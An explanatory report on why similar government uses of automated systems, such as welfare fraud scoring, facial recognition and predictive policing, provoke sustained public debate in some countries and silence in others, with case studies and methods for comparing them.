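# Why similar AI deployments provoke debate in one country and silence in another

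## The systems, the countries and the question

Governments in many countries use software to check welfare claims, recognise faces and direct police patrols. The systems are often similar across countries, but public reactions differ greatly. In Australia, an automated scheme that the press nicknamed Robodebt sent welfare recipients demands for money that many of them did not owe. A royal commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

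Sweden's Social Insurance Agency also used software to score benefit applicants for likely fraud. It had done so since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International (National Technology News, *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*). The practice drew little public notice until November 2024, when the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of it. The agency withdrew the model the following summer. The data protection authority, IMY, then closed its inquiry without deciding whether the scoring had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

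Why did one country argue for years while the other hardly noticed? In this report, a deployment is the use of an automated system on real people by a government or company, including in pilots. Public debate is sustained, two-sided argument about a deployment in the news media, parliament, the courts or the streets. Silence is the absence of such argument, whether because people do not know about the system, do not object to it, cannot get their objections heard or are afraid to speak.

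### How the systems work

Welfare agencies run the first group of systems, which affect benefit claimants. The simplest method is data matching, in which an agency compares what a claimant has declared with another body's records and treats a mismatch as grounds for an investigation or a demand for repayment. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, describes a Dutch system from the mid-2000s that compared a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. Robodebt also used data matching, comparing benefit records with averaged income data from the tax office.

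In data matching, officials write the rule in advance. Risk scoring usually starts with software searching past cases for characteristics that went with error or fraud. The agency then applies the pattern to current claimants. Cnaf, France's family benefits fund, gives a fairly full account of its own system in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The system uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each characteristic a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. The resulting score estimates the probability that the fund has overpaid a household by more than €600 over six months. The inputs include income relative to the minimum wage, the employment status of the claimant and any partner, and the number of times the household has moved on and off the minimum income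 benefit. The fund leaves out nationality, gender and address. An inspector sees the score along with other information and decides whether to open a check.

The number of people such a system affects depends on whether one counts scores or checks. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net counts more than 13 million scores a month, drawn from the data of more than 32 million people. Cnaf counts checks, and says the algorithm selected 6.5% of the 2.5 million its inspectors carried out in 2024, or roughly 160,000. Both figures can be right, because nearly every household is scored but few are inspected.

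*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the Dutch state used a system called SyRI to pool records from tax, welfare, police and municipal bodies and flag people for investigation, while keeping both the risk model and the algorithm secret.

Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into a set of numbers and calculates how closely two such sets match. A one-to-one check compares a person with a single claimed identity, as when US border officers compare a departing traveller with the matching passport information. In a database search, police use a picture of someone they cannot name to look for similar faces. This is the most common police use, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Facial Recognition in the Public Sector*, a policy brief from about 2021. Such a search covers everyone whose photograph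 is in the database, and some American mugshot databases include people who were never charged.

Live facial recognition goes further by comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist as cameras film them. The German Marshall Fund lists the Buenos Aires subway and police forces in London and South Wales among the users. Travellers at a border gate normally know they are being checked, but people crossing a square may not, which affects how likely they are to complain.

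Predictive policing software estimates where crime will happen or who will be involved. Place-based systems use the type, location and time of past crimes to rank small areas by the estimated chance of another offence, so that commanders can send patrols to the highest-ranked areas. PredPol in Los Angeles and PRECOBS in the German state of Baden-Württemberg were place-based. Person-based systems estimate the chance that a particular individual will offend, as HART did for the police in Durham, England. Residents of a flagged district may see more patrols without learning why. Zajko points to research on a feedback loop in these systems, in which data about a group lead to closer surveillance of it and so to more data about it.

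He argues more broadly that most of the problems with automated welfare are old, because officials suspected, sorted and watched the poor long before they had computers. If so, the technology's novelty probably explains little of the difference between countries.

### The gap between use and debate

Similar systems in Sweden and the Netherlands allow a nearly direct comparison. *Sweden is tracking job-seekers online to crack down on public benefits fraud* (Min, 2025) describes how Sweden's employment agency checks the IP addresses of unemployed people who use its website. An IP address gives a device's rough location, so the agency can spot claimants who are abroad without permission. It had flagged about 4,000 of them. The Dutch system had led to a scandal, an apology and a regulator's call for an investigation, but Min wrote that nobody had raised similar concerns in Sweden.

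The two systems differed, though. The Dutch benefits agency, UWV, had placed secret cookies (small tracking files) on the devices of visitors to its websites, according to DutchNews.nl's *Benefits agency UWV breached privacy rules with IP monitoring* (2023). UWV later maintained that the law allows the use of IP data for supervision, and that only the collection through cookies and the large-scale processing broke the rules. The Swedish checks had also been public knowledge for only about three months when Min wrote. The contrast is suggestive, but differences in law and in how long each system had been public could explain part of it.

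The table sets out the main cases. "By" marks a latest possible date: the use or the debate may have begun earlier.

| Country | System | In use from | First sustained debate | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Robodebt, automated welfare debts | 2015 (pilot), 2016 (full scale) | Early 2017 | Ended 2019–2020; royal commission; compensation | SBS News |
| Netherlands | SyRI, welfare fraud flags | 2003 | By early 2020 | Court found the legislation unlawful, February 2020 | van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius |
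| Netherlands | IP tracking of unemployed people | 2022 | July 2023 | Agency had halted it in early 2023 | DutchNews.nl |
| Sweden | IP checks on unemployed people | By June 2025 | None by September 2025 | About 4,000 people flagged | Min |
| Sweden | Fraud scores for benefit applicants | By 2013 | November 2024 | Withdrawn, summer 2025 | Lighthouse Reports; IMY |
| France | Risk scores for family benefits | By about 2018 | By October 2024 | New model in January 2026; 25 organisations in court for a ban | La Quadrature du Net; Cnaf |
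| United States (Los Angeles) | PredPol and LASER, predictive policing | 2009 and 2011 | By 2020 | Police dropped both | Data Justice Lab survey, described below |
| United States (San Francisco) | Facial recognition by city bodies | No single date | By 2019 | City ban with exemptions, 2019 | German Marshall Fund |

An explanation has to account for the gap between the two date columns. The gap is at least eleven years for the Swedish fraud scores. For Robodebt, it is about six months from the full launch, or less than two years from the pilot. The Dutch IP tracking had already stopped when the argument about it began.

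The length of the gap depends on the starting point. SyRI's could be as long as seventeen years if counted from 2003, when several Dutch bodies first agreed to exchange data, but it is seven at most if counted from 2013, when a change in the law let more bodies take part.

### From deployment to debate

Before a country debates an AI deployment, someone outside the body responsible for it must learn that the system exists, gather evidence of what it does and get that evidence to a wide audience. Then a court, a parliament, a regulator or embarrassment must compel that body to answer.

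The Dutch IP tracking went through all of this quickly. The broadcaster NOS and the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur revealed it on 15 July 2023. Ten days later parliament had sent written questions to the minister for social affairs. In October Van Gennip (2023) answered that the developers of the scan had not known that the IP addresses came from cookies. In November the data protection authority said it would oversee a review of 703 cases in which the agency might have wrongly cut benefits or imposed fines, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP oversees UWV recovery operation after illegal use of algorithm* (2023) reports.

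In 2018, the body that supervises Sweden's Social Insurance Agency concluded that the agency's fraud-scoring algorithm did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding, and no sustained public argument followed, seemingly because the evidence lacked an audience until 2024. Lighthouse Reports filed its first information request in October 2021 and, after three years of refusals, obtained the supervisor's dataset on more than 6,000 people whom the algorithm had flagged in 2017. Its tests found that the model disproportionately selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Publication prompted the data protection authority to intervene, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

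Public debate is neither enough to ensure that a harmful system is corrected nor necessary for it. Robodebt ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The Dutch IP tracking ended without public pressure, after government lawyers had advised against it and an internal UWV paper had noted that a pause would end the unlawful processing of claimants' data.

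Silence can also mean that nothing has gone wrong. Swedish law already requires unemployed claimants to be in the country and looking for work, and many Swedes may think an IP check is a reasonable way to enforce it. Other systems probably do too little harm to argue about. Cnaf counts 31.5 million checks in 2024, most of which did not involve an inspector, and some checks lead to back payments to the claimant. But silence is weak evidence of consent when claimants cannot know that software selected them, and claimants did not know this in the Swedish fraud scoring.

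### Candidate causes

Several things could lengthen or shorten the gap, and more than one may be at work in the same country:

- Media structure covers who owns and funds a country's news outlets, whom they serve and how close they are to political parties, all of which may affect whether a story about welfare claimants gets published and followed up.
- Advocacy capacity is the money, staff, legal standing, expertise and allies that groups can bring to a challenge.
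- Release timing matters if a system starts, or becomes known, during an election or a crisis, soon after a similar scandal, or on a day when other stories fill the news.
- Blocking power is the legal ability of a court, regulator, council or parliament to stop a deployment, which gives critics something to win.
- Discovery is the moment when outsiders learn that a system exists or does harm, and it may come through a leak, an official announcement or a letter to the person affected.
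- Attitudes and harm may make the other causes unnecessary, if people in one country trust the agency more or the system there hurts fewer of them.

The broadest early evidence on these causes comes from the Data Justice Lab, a British research group. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 automated government systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States that authorities had paused, cancelled or banned in advance. The researchers counted the factors behind each decision, often more than one. Officials' doubts about effectiveness played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. The researchers found that in many cases press coverage first drew attention to a little-known system.

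The press and advocacy groups may well be important, as these counts suggest, but the counts cannot show how often press criticism or a lawsuit achieved nothing, because every system in the collection met some kind of resistance or doubt. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, which favours systems somebody had already written about. Of the 61 cases, 33 come from North America. A fair test of the causes needs to include the deployments that such a search misses, including those that continued without objection.

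## Deciding whether a country is debating or silent

Debates leave articles, court files and parliamentary records. A researcher who finds none of these may have looked in the wrong place or the wrong language. Comparing countries therefore requires a measure of debate that works in each of them, and a way to find out why debate is lacking.

### Measuring debate

The most common measure is the number of news stories about a deployment each month. Raw totals are higher in countries with many newspapers and good digital archives, so a better measure is the share of stories in a fixed set of outlets that concern the deployment. The count also depends on the search terms. Stories about Robodebt are easy to find because of its nickname, but a scoring model without a name may appear only as "the agency's checks". Ten reprints of one wire report count as ten stories even if nobody in them objects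 to anything, so somebody has to read a sample to check for actual debate.

Parliamentary questions have a date, a named author and usually a reply, so they show that an argument has reached the government. But parliaments have different rules on who may ask and how often, and opposition members sometimes raise matters that few people outside parliament care about.

Lawsuits depend on money and on who has the right to sue. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that lawyers in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement for disabled people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut. Where the people affected have no such lawyers, the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that they don't object.

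Regulators can act without any public argument, as Sweden's supervisory body did in 2018 when it criticised the fraud scores. Their decisions show that an institution noticed a problem, but they are weaker evidence that the public did.

Street protests are probably the least useful measure of debate about welfare systems. Johnson and colleagues found only a few in-person demonstrations, all against systems intended for a particular place, such as facial recognition at a Brooklyn apartment complex. When the people affected lived far apart, as benefit claimants usually do, critics made their case online.

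Opposition to wind farms shows how a single measure can mislead when comparing countries. Leah Stokes and her colleagues found that Canadian opponents tended to protest, while Americans relied mainly on the courts, according to the climate news site Heatmap. Counting only protests could make Canada look more divided, while counting only lawsuits could make the United States look more divided. Most of the protests were also small, with a median of 23 participants in the United States and an average of about 30 in Canada.

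A workable rule has to combine the measures. Debate counts as sustained if, within twelve months, it appears in at least three months and in at least two of four arenas: the news media, parliament, courts or regulators, and street protests. Both critics and defenders of the deployment must also be on record.

The Dutch tracking of unemployed people's IP addresses passes this test, since the press, parliament and the data protection authority all took it up between July and November 2023. The Swedish fraud scores fail it in 2018, when the supervisor and the agency disagreed but hardly anyone else took part. The thresholds are arbitrary, so a researcher should also try two months and six months, and treat any case that changes category as borderline.

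The rule classifies a deployment for a given period, because the same country can be silent about it at one time and debate it at another. For example, the law behind SyRI passed quietly, years before the court case.

### Four kinds of silence

A deployment that fails the test may do so for very different reasons.

| Kind of silence | What is happening | Sign that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The people affected do not know that the system exists | Earlier complaints concern the outcome and never mention software; objections to the system follow soon after someone reveals it |
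| Accepted | People know about the system, could object safely and cheaply, and do not | Awareness is high, complaint channels are open but little used, and anonymous surveys show support |
| Unheard | People object, but the press, parliament and courts do not take it up | Appeals, helplines or online groups are busy while news counts stay near zero |
| Suppressed | People object in private but keep quiet out of fear or dependence | Objections appear when the risk falls, for example in anonymous interviews or after a change of government |

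Jordan's Takaful programme, which uses an algorithm to decide which households receive cash aid, looks like a case of unheard objections. The government launched it in May 2019 with World Bank funding. In October 2022 the agency in charge told Human Rights Watch that it no longer used the algorithm to set the amount of aid, because people had complained that the results were arbitrary and confusing. In Johnson and colleagues' timeline, large media outlets took up the story only in June 2023, after the complaints had changed the system and Human Rights Watch had published its investigation. But the researchers searched in English, so they could have missed an earlier argument in Arabic.

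Surveys can help identify acceptance, but a national majority may hide the views of the people most affected. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of Indian respondents supported using facial recognition to identify protesters, but the protesters themselves may well have been in the other 40%.

People may also keep quiet about an injustice they can plainly see. McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes an experiment that Gamson, Fireman and Rytina reported in 1982. They paid 33 groups to discuss "community standards" in the case of a man accused of immoral conduct by the oil company that was taking away his petrol station. The person in charge pressed participants harder and harder to make statements in the company's favour, until it was obvious that the research was a front. Slightly fewer than half resisted. An observer who saw only the others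 might have thought they agreed with the company.

The kinds of silence can overlap. In Sweden, claimants did not know that software had scored them, while the supervisor's staff knew and objected, but no one listened. In such cases it makes sense to classify the silence separately for each group.

### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Silence is hardest to interpret when people know about a harm and are legally free to complain, but do not. Matthew Crenson, an American political scientist, examined an example in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), and Lukes (2021) recounts the study in detail in *Power*.

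Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson found that, across American cities, neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population was enough to explain why some took up the issue sooner than others.

Crenson thought the main difference between the two cities was the dominant employer. U.S. Steel had built Gary, which owed its prosperity to the company, whereas East Chicago had several steel firms. People in Gary who might have raised the issue stayed silent because they anticipated the company's reaction. According to Crenson, U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep them silent, without threats or lobbying.

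When activists pressed U.S. Steel for a clear position, its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. One activist thought an open fight might have achieved more. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Crenson argued that even then, the company influenced the contents of the new ordinance, though it seldom intervened in the discussions.

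Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Comparing two cities cannot show whether the employer or the party mattered more, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Among those cities, air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry said nothing about it.

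Strong political parties also tended to keep air pollution off the agenda, since clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party no specific favours to hand out. But in cities where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to come up, apparently because the party hoped to gain influence with industry. Crenson also found that one issue could displace another. Cities concerned with business development tended to ignore dirty air.

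*Air Pollution's Impact on Political Participation in the U.S* (Hunnicutt and Henderson, 2023) finds that pollution reduces political participation because it threatens people's health and makes collective action harder. This might help explain why both cities were slow to act, but it does not explain why Gary took thirteen years longer, since the air was equally bad in both.

### Whether anyone can observe a non-event

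Some political scientists doubted that this kind of research was possible. Nelson Polsby argued in 1963, before Crenson's book appeared, that for everything that happens there are infinitely many things that do not, and that outsiders who choose which non-events matter are likely to prejudice the result. He was willing to study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and failed to get, but not outcomes that only the researcher thought they should want.

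Raymond Wolfinger raised a different difficulty in 1971. If a theory predicts that people will protest and they do not, either somebody's power prevented them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

Lukes replies that power may have kept people quiet even where nobody can prove it. To show that it did, he says, a researcher needs good reason to think people would otherwise have acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that prevented them. In Gary, the reason is that people generally don't want to breathe poisoned air, and similar people in other cities did demand cleaner air, while the mechanism is U.S. Steel's reputation.

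This seems a good answer to Polsby, at least where a comparison exists. If one country has argued about a system and its neighbour has not argued about a very similar one, the researcher has not picked the missing debate at random. It answers Wolfinger less fully. Lukes accepts that the argument about Gary assumes cleaner air would not have meant unemployment. If residents believed it would, some may have chosen to accept the smoke to keep the jobs. In a city with one dominant employer, that choice is very hard to distinguish from fear.

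Where there is no close comparison, Lukes suggests looking at what people do when control weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a way out. In India, lower castes often took up Brahmin customs to rise, and many Untouchables converted to religions that proclaimed equality. This suggests that the caste system was not the genuine consensus on values it could appear to be, though Lukes concedes that such evidence is never conclusive.

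For an automated system, the equivalent might be a leak, a change of government or a new right of appeal. If many people then object, their earlier silence probably did not mean they accepted the system, although hostile news coverage can also persuade people to object to something that had not bothered them.

### How rare opposition is

Research on protest has a related problem, which McAdam calls selection on the dependent variable. Scholars choose their cases by the outcome they want to explain. Most had studied large, successful movements and could usually find a threat or a political opportunity behind each one, but they missed the threats and opportunities that had led to nothing.

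McAdam and Hilary Boudet instead began with places where opposition seemed likely. Their book *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) compares 20 American communities that were possible sites for major energy projects. The US Environmental Protection Agency considered each project a significant environmental risk and required a formal review, so the risk was officially recognized and public.

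Only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, and it did not last long. McAdam counts 28 protests, 24 of them in that community, with no arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. He concludes that an objective threat is a poor predictor of a movement, and that much depends on whether people come to see it as a threat to their group.

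Twenty communities in one country is a small sample, and a movement is a stricter test than a debate, since speeches at a hearing and letters to a newspaper could amount to a debate without a movement forming. Even so, the result suggests that silence is the normal response to a risky project. The same may be true of automated systems, which are usually much harder to see than a gas terminal.

Later researchers have used similar designs. *The distribution of conflict and attention across energy infrastructure* compares several types of project and avoids selecting exceptional controversies such as the Keystone XL pipeline. Stokes and her colleagues matched a list of completed wind farms from government databases with news articles from 2000 to 2016. Students then read thousands of articles and recorded whether and how people had opposed each project, according to Inside Climate News' *Is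 Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* Such a dataset includes wind farms that nobody opposed but omits those that opponents stopped before completion, so the method may undercount the most effective opposition.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how opposition to an automated system develops. They examined 40 systems that critics had campaigned against or that an organisation had already abandoned because of actual or potential harm. By the time they wrote, 24 had ended in abandonment. Sixteen of the 40 campaigns took place outside the United States. The researchers built a timeline for each case and identified six phases:

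1. **Discovery:** outsiders learn that the system exists or may do harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics collect evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed home-care algorithm would do to them.
3. **Dissemination:** critics take the evidence to a wider audience through the press, social media or protests.
4. **Dialogue:** the organisation responds, sometimes by denying the harm or attacking the critic.
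5. **Decision:** the organisation repairs, keeps or drops the system, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. **Death:** the organisation shuts the system down and deals with what it has left behind. Most organisations did not reopen past decisions.

The phases can repeat, change order or fail to happen. They can also pass quickly. In the United States, the National Eating Disorders Association had been running its chatbot, Tessa, for 15 months when a radio report revealed that it would replace the helpline staff. Five days later, an activist published screenshots of Tessa's harmful advice, and an executive accused her of lying. Two days after that, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down. Pittsburgh's police, by contrast, used predictive software for more than a year before the public learned of it.

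Systems in consumer products were generally withdrawn faster than those that governments used on people who might not know about them. This fits the idea that much of the silence about public-sector systems comes from people not knowing that the systems exist.

The phases also help describe silence, because they show how far an argument got before it stopped. Sweden had reached the diagnosis phase for its fraud scores by 2018 but did not reach dissemination until 2024. A country has not reached discovery if nobody outside the agency has heard of the system.

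The 40 cases cannot show why some countries never begin. Suppose that 20 of 200 deployments led to campaigns, and that the press had reported early on 16 of those 20. Whether early coverage mattered depends on how many of the 200 deployments the press covered, so studying only the 20 campaigns could make coverage look decisive when it wasn't. If the press covered 50 deployments, coverage probably did matter, because 32% of the covered deployments led to a campaign, against fewer than 3% of the rest. If the press covered 160, the rate was 10% both with and without coverage, so coverage made no visible difference.

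The figure of 24 out of 40 also does not mean that most criticised algorithms are abandoned. The researchers selected cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct events, which probably favours the more dramatic ones. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so PredPol is in the total even though other American police departments kept it. A comparison between places needs a separate entry for each city or country that used the product. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) is also selective. It maps 649 cases of resistance to energy projects, over a quarter of which ended in cancellation, suspension or delay, but it does not cover projects that met no resistance.

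### How records mislead

Researchers often look for cases in incident databases, which collect reports of harm from automated systems. Johnson and colleagues reviewed every report posted by the end of 2023 in three of these databases: the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which are general collections, and Not My AI, which covers Latin America. Most of the cases in the crowd-sourced databases came from the United States, as did most of those in the academic articles the team read.

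They tried to correct for this by adding the Latin American database and searching for phrases such as "China algorithmic harm", but they searched in English and acknowledge that they probably missed cases elsewhere. The 16 campaigns outside the United States therefore partly reflect a targeted search and can't be used to estimate how common such campaigns are. A country with no entries in an incident database may have had a long debate in a language the contributors do not read.

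Scandals also lead to more documentation. Zajko takes most of his recent examples of welfare surveillance from the Netherlands, and explains that it is one of the best-documented digital welfare states largely because of the reporting that followed SyRI. A researcher who picks well-documented countries will therefore tend to pick ones that have already had a debate. The Netherlands may look unusually keen on welfare surveillance only because more journalists and researchers have investigated it there.

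*Algorithm of Interest* (Agirbas, 2024), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, compares Robodebt, SyRI and the algorithm that standardised British school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020. Agirbas chose these cases because they had sparked public debate and left plenty of material, and passed over others that had not. This is reasonable for his question, which is how people talk about fairness in such scandals, but a sample containing only scandals cannot explain why they occur. All three countries, for instance, are market economies under the rule of law, as are many countries where similar systems attracted little notice.

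Much of the Australian evidence exists only because there was a debate. The royal commission on Robodebt received 1,099 submissions and published 602 of them, many describing how the debts had affected people's lives. Claimants in a country without an inquiry may have had similar experiences but no occasion to write them down.

A fairer sample would start with records that do not depend on anyone complaining, such as budgets, tenders, official registers and suppliers' customer lists. Open governments publish more of these records than secretive ones, so the sample will still miss some deployments, most likely in countries where people have the least chance of finding out about them.

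## Choosing deployments that are alike enough to compare

Once a researcher has a list of deployments that does not depend on complaints, they can pair a country where people debated a deployment with one where they did not. The comparison is of little use if the two systems did different things, which was the problem with the Swedish and Dutch IP checks.

### What has to match

Systems with the same label can do different things. "Facial recognition" covers both a passport gate and a search through millions of photographs, so a researcher has to ask what data each system takes in, what it produces and how people use the result.

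To measure scale, a researcher has to count the same thing in both countries, so the French fund's inspections should be compared with another country's inspections, not with the number of households scored there. The stakes are what a person loses through a bad decision and how soon they can get it back. A failed match at a border gate usually delays a traveller by a few minutes, while a wrong exam grade can lose a student a university place.

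Error rates are harder to compare, because measuring them requires knowing the correct answer. Kippin and Cairney (2021), in *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK*, cite research on the grades that teachers in England predict in a normal year. Only 16% of students received accurate predictions for all three of their A-levels, the exams that decide university entry, and 75% received predictions that were too high. When an algorithm lowered 36% of teachers' A-level grades in England in 2020, nobody could tell how many of those changes were mistakes. The share of decisions overturned on appeal is a possible substitute, but it depends on how easy it is to appeal.

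Some affected groups may also find it easier to object than others. Students who all get their results on the same morning, and have parents and teachers to support them, can organise much more easily than benefit claimants who have never met.

Visibility means whether people know about a system, and how early. Johnson and colleagues found that some organisations that announced their plans in advance, as Missouri did with its home-care algorithm, dropped them before they could do harm. But visibility may itself cause debate, so a researcher who matches two countries on it can't test whether it explains the difference between them. The two cases should match on everything except the cause being tested.

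How hard a system is to replace also matters if the comparison covers outcomes as well as debate. In Johnson and colleagues' cases, stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than software that other procedures depended on. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for care, officials had to rush to find another way to allocate that care.

### Similar countries and identical products

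A most-similar comparison pairs two places that are alike in most respects but differ in the outcome. The researcher then looks for the few remaining differences that could explain the outcome. John Stuart Mill set out the logic in 1843 but doubted it could work for whole nations, because no two nations are alike in every respect but one. Even two cities, Gary and East Chicago, differed in more than their main employer.

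The four nations of the United Kingdom are about as close a match as researchers are likely to find. *Early policy response to COVID-19 in education*, which compares their school policies in the first six months of the pandemic, argues that this closeness gives them an opportunity to exchange evidence and learn from one another. A shared language, press or university system makes two countries easier to compare, but it also makes explanations harder to test, because an argument in one country spreads more easily to the other.

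Comparing a single product across countries solves part of the problem, because its function is the same everywhere and its error rate is probably similar. The predictive policing software PredPol is an example within one country. Palo Alto dropped it while dozens of other American cities still had contracts, many of them previously undisclosed. A product can be hard to follow over time, though. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, so a search for the old name would miss later developments.

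### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity project that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, photographs a person's face and irises with a sphere called the Orb, confirms that they are a unique human and issues a digital ID. Where local rules allow, the company has also paid people in its own cryptocurrency, WLD, for signing up.

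Worldcoin launched on 24 July 2023, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin faces setback in Kenya as operations halted*. Nine days later Kenya became the first country to suspend it. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 350,000 Kenyans had already signed up, each receiving 25 tokens. A spokesperson said the company had paused scanning partly to limit the crowds.

Other countries followed at very different speeds. In December 2023, Fortune reported that scanning had stopped in France, Brazil and India. The project's foundation said that the French and Brazilian operations had only ever been limited previews, and that the Indian pause was temporary. Spain's data protection authority imposed a temporary ban, which the High Court upheld in March 2024, according to BitPinas' *Huwag Dito! List of Countries Where Worldcoin is Banned or Investigated*. Indonesia's communications ministry suspended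 the project's permit in May 2025 after public complaints. Biometric Update's *Indonesia suspends World, Kenya says delete biometric data* adds that the local operator had not registered as the law required. The German broadcaster DW describes investigations in Germany and France.

| Country | What happened | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Government suspended the project | August 2023 | Fortune |
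| Kenya | Order to delete biometric data | By May 2025 | Biometric Update |
| France, Brazil | Company ended what it called previews | By December 2023 | Fortune |
| India | Company paused scanning | By December 2023 | Fortune |
| Germany, France | Authorities investigated | By about March 2024 | DW |
| Spain | Temporary ban, upheld in court | By March 2024 | BitPinas |
| Spain | Authority told the company to delete Spanish users' data | December 2024 | BitPinas |
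| Indonesia | Ministry suspended the permit | May 2025 | Biometric Update |

Countries where World met little resistance are much harder to identify. News sites compile lists of bans and investigations, but nobody seems to compile a list of countries where people had their eyes scanned and little controversy followed. Incident databases have the same selection problem.

The United States might be a quiet case. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World now offers Zoom's business customers a way to prove that people on a call are human, and will put Orbs in clients' offices. Its first partners include Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck. But the company did not offer tokens to Americans when it launched, and although the product is the same, an employee scanned at a financial firm has very different stakes from a Kenyan who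 joins a crowd for 25 tokens. Some of the partners also have a financial interest in the project's success, since Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm and the investment firm Pantera have both bought WLD.

Privacy law does not explain the differences very well. Spain, France and Germany all apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, yet Spain had imposed a ban while the other two were still investigating. Payment seems a more promising explanation, since it probably draws crowds, which attract officials' attention. Testing this would require sign-up figures and token rules both for countries that acted and for those that did nothing.

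The suspensions also don't show that the public objected. In Kenya, hundreds of thousands of people had chosen to take part before the government stopped them, nine days after the launch. They were paid, so their choice is weaker evidence of approval, but a suspension that early is hardly evidence of sustained public debate.

### Clearview AI and the difference between a ruling and a debate

The American company Clearview AI sells access to a database of faces that its software has copied from websites and social media. Every client searches the same database, which includes people in countries where the company does no business. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Clearview has no presence in the United Kingdom and no British police clients.

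Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal found that the company's activities fell outside the scope of the law, so the regulator had no power to act (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment on territorial and material scope*). A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide Clearview's objections to the substance of the penalty (A&O Shearman, *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal decision*). In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on the question of jurisdiction (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

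After three and a half years, the tribunals had still not settled whether the fine was justified. The campaign group Privacy International joined the case in 2025, so it involved more than a company and a regulator. But legal proceedings alone do not meet the test for sustained debate.

In New York, by contrast, the police had a contract with Clearview that drew no criticism for months because the public did not know about it, according to Johnson and colleagues. Counting only rulings would have made Britain look more affected than New York, where officers were using the system.

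Different rulings don't necessarily reflect different public attitudes. Two British tribunals reached opposite conclusions about the same company under the same law. Regulators in two countries who disagree about a product may just be reading a legal definition differently.

### The exam grades of 2020

The exam grades of summer 2020 caused a very large public debate. In March, the governments responsible for schools in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had closed them and cancelled exams. Each government asked teachers to estimate grades and told an exams agency to adjust the estimates with an algorithm, so that the results would be credible when compared with those of earlier years.

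The adjustment, known as standardisation, relied partly on each school's past results. Suppose a school had not produced an A in chemistry for years. A simple model based on that record would lower even the best student's predicted A to a B. The agencies did not publish the details at first, and the early objections were mild and mostly technical, as Kippin and Cairney describe.

Scotland published its results on 4 August. The agency had lowered 124,564 of 511,070 grades, and 45,454 of them fell from an A–C pass to a D or below. Three days later about a hundred students protested in Glasgow against what they called a postcode lottery. On 11 August the education secretary, John Swinney, restored the teachers' estimates.

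Either side could cite the figures. In Highers, which Scottish students use to enter university, standardisation cut the pass rate by 15.2 percentage points in the most deprived areas and by 6.9 points in the least deprived. But compared with 2019, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points in the most deprived areas and 2.9 points in the least deprived, so the gap narrowed slightly. Ministers elsewhere in the UK also pointed to their overall results, largely without success. Students probably cared more about the grade their teacher had expected them to get than about the previous year's national average.

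The UK government, which runs English schools, saw this happen but kept its algorithm. The day before its own results came out, it promised that students could appeal to use a mock exam result or sit an exam in the autumn, but a similar outcry still followed.

| Exam | Results published | Teachers' estimates lowered | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 4 August | 24% of grades | Restored estimates, 11 August |
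| England | 13 August | 36% of grades | Restored estimates, 17 August |
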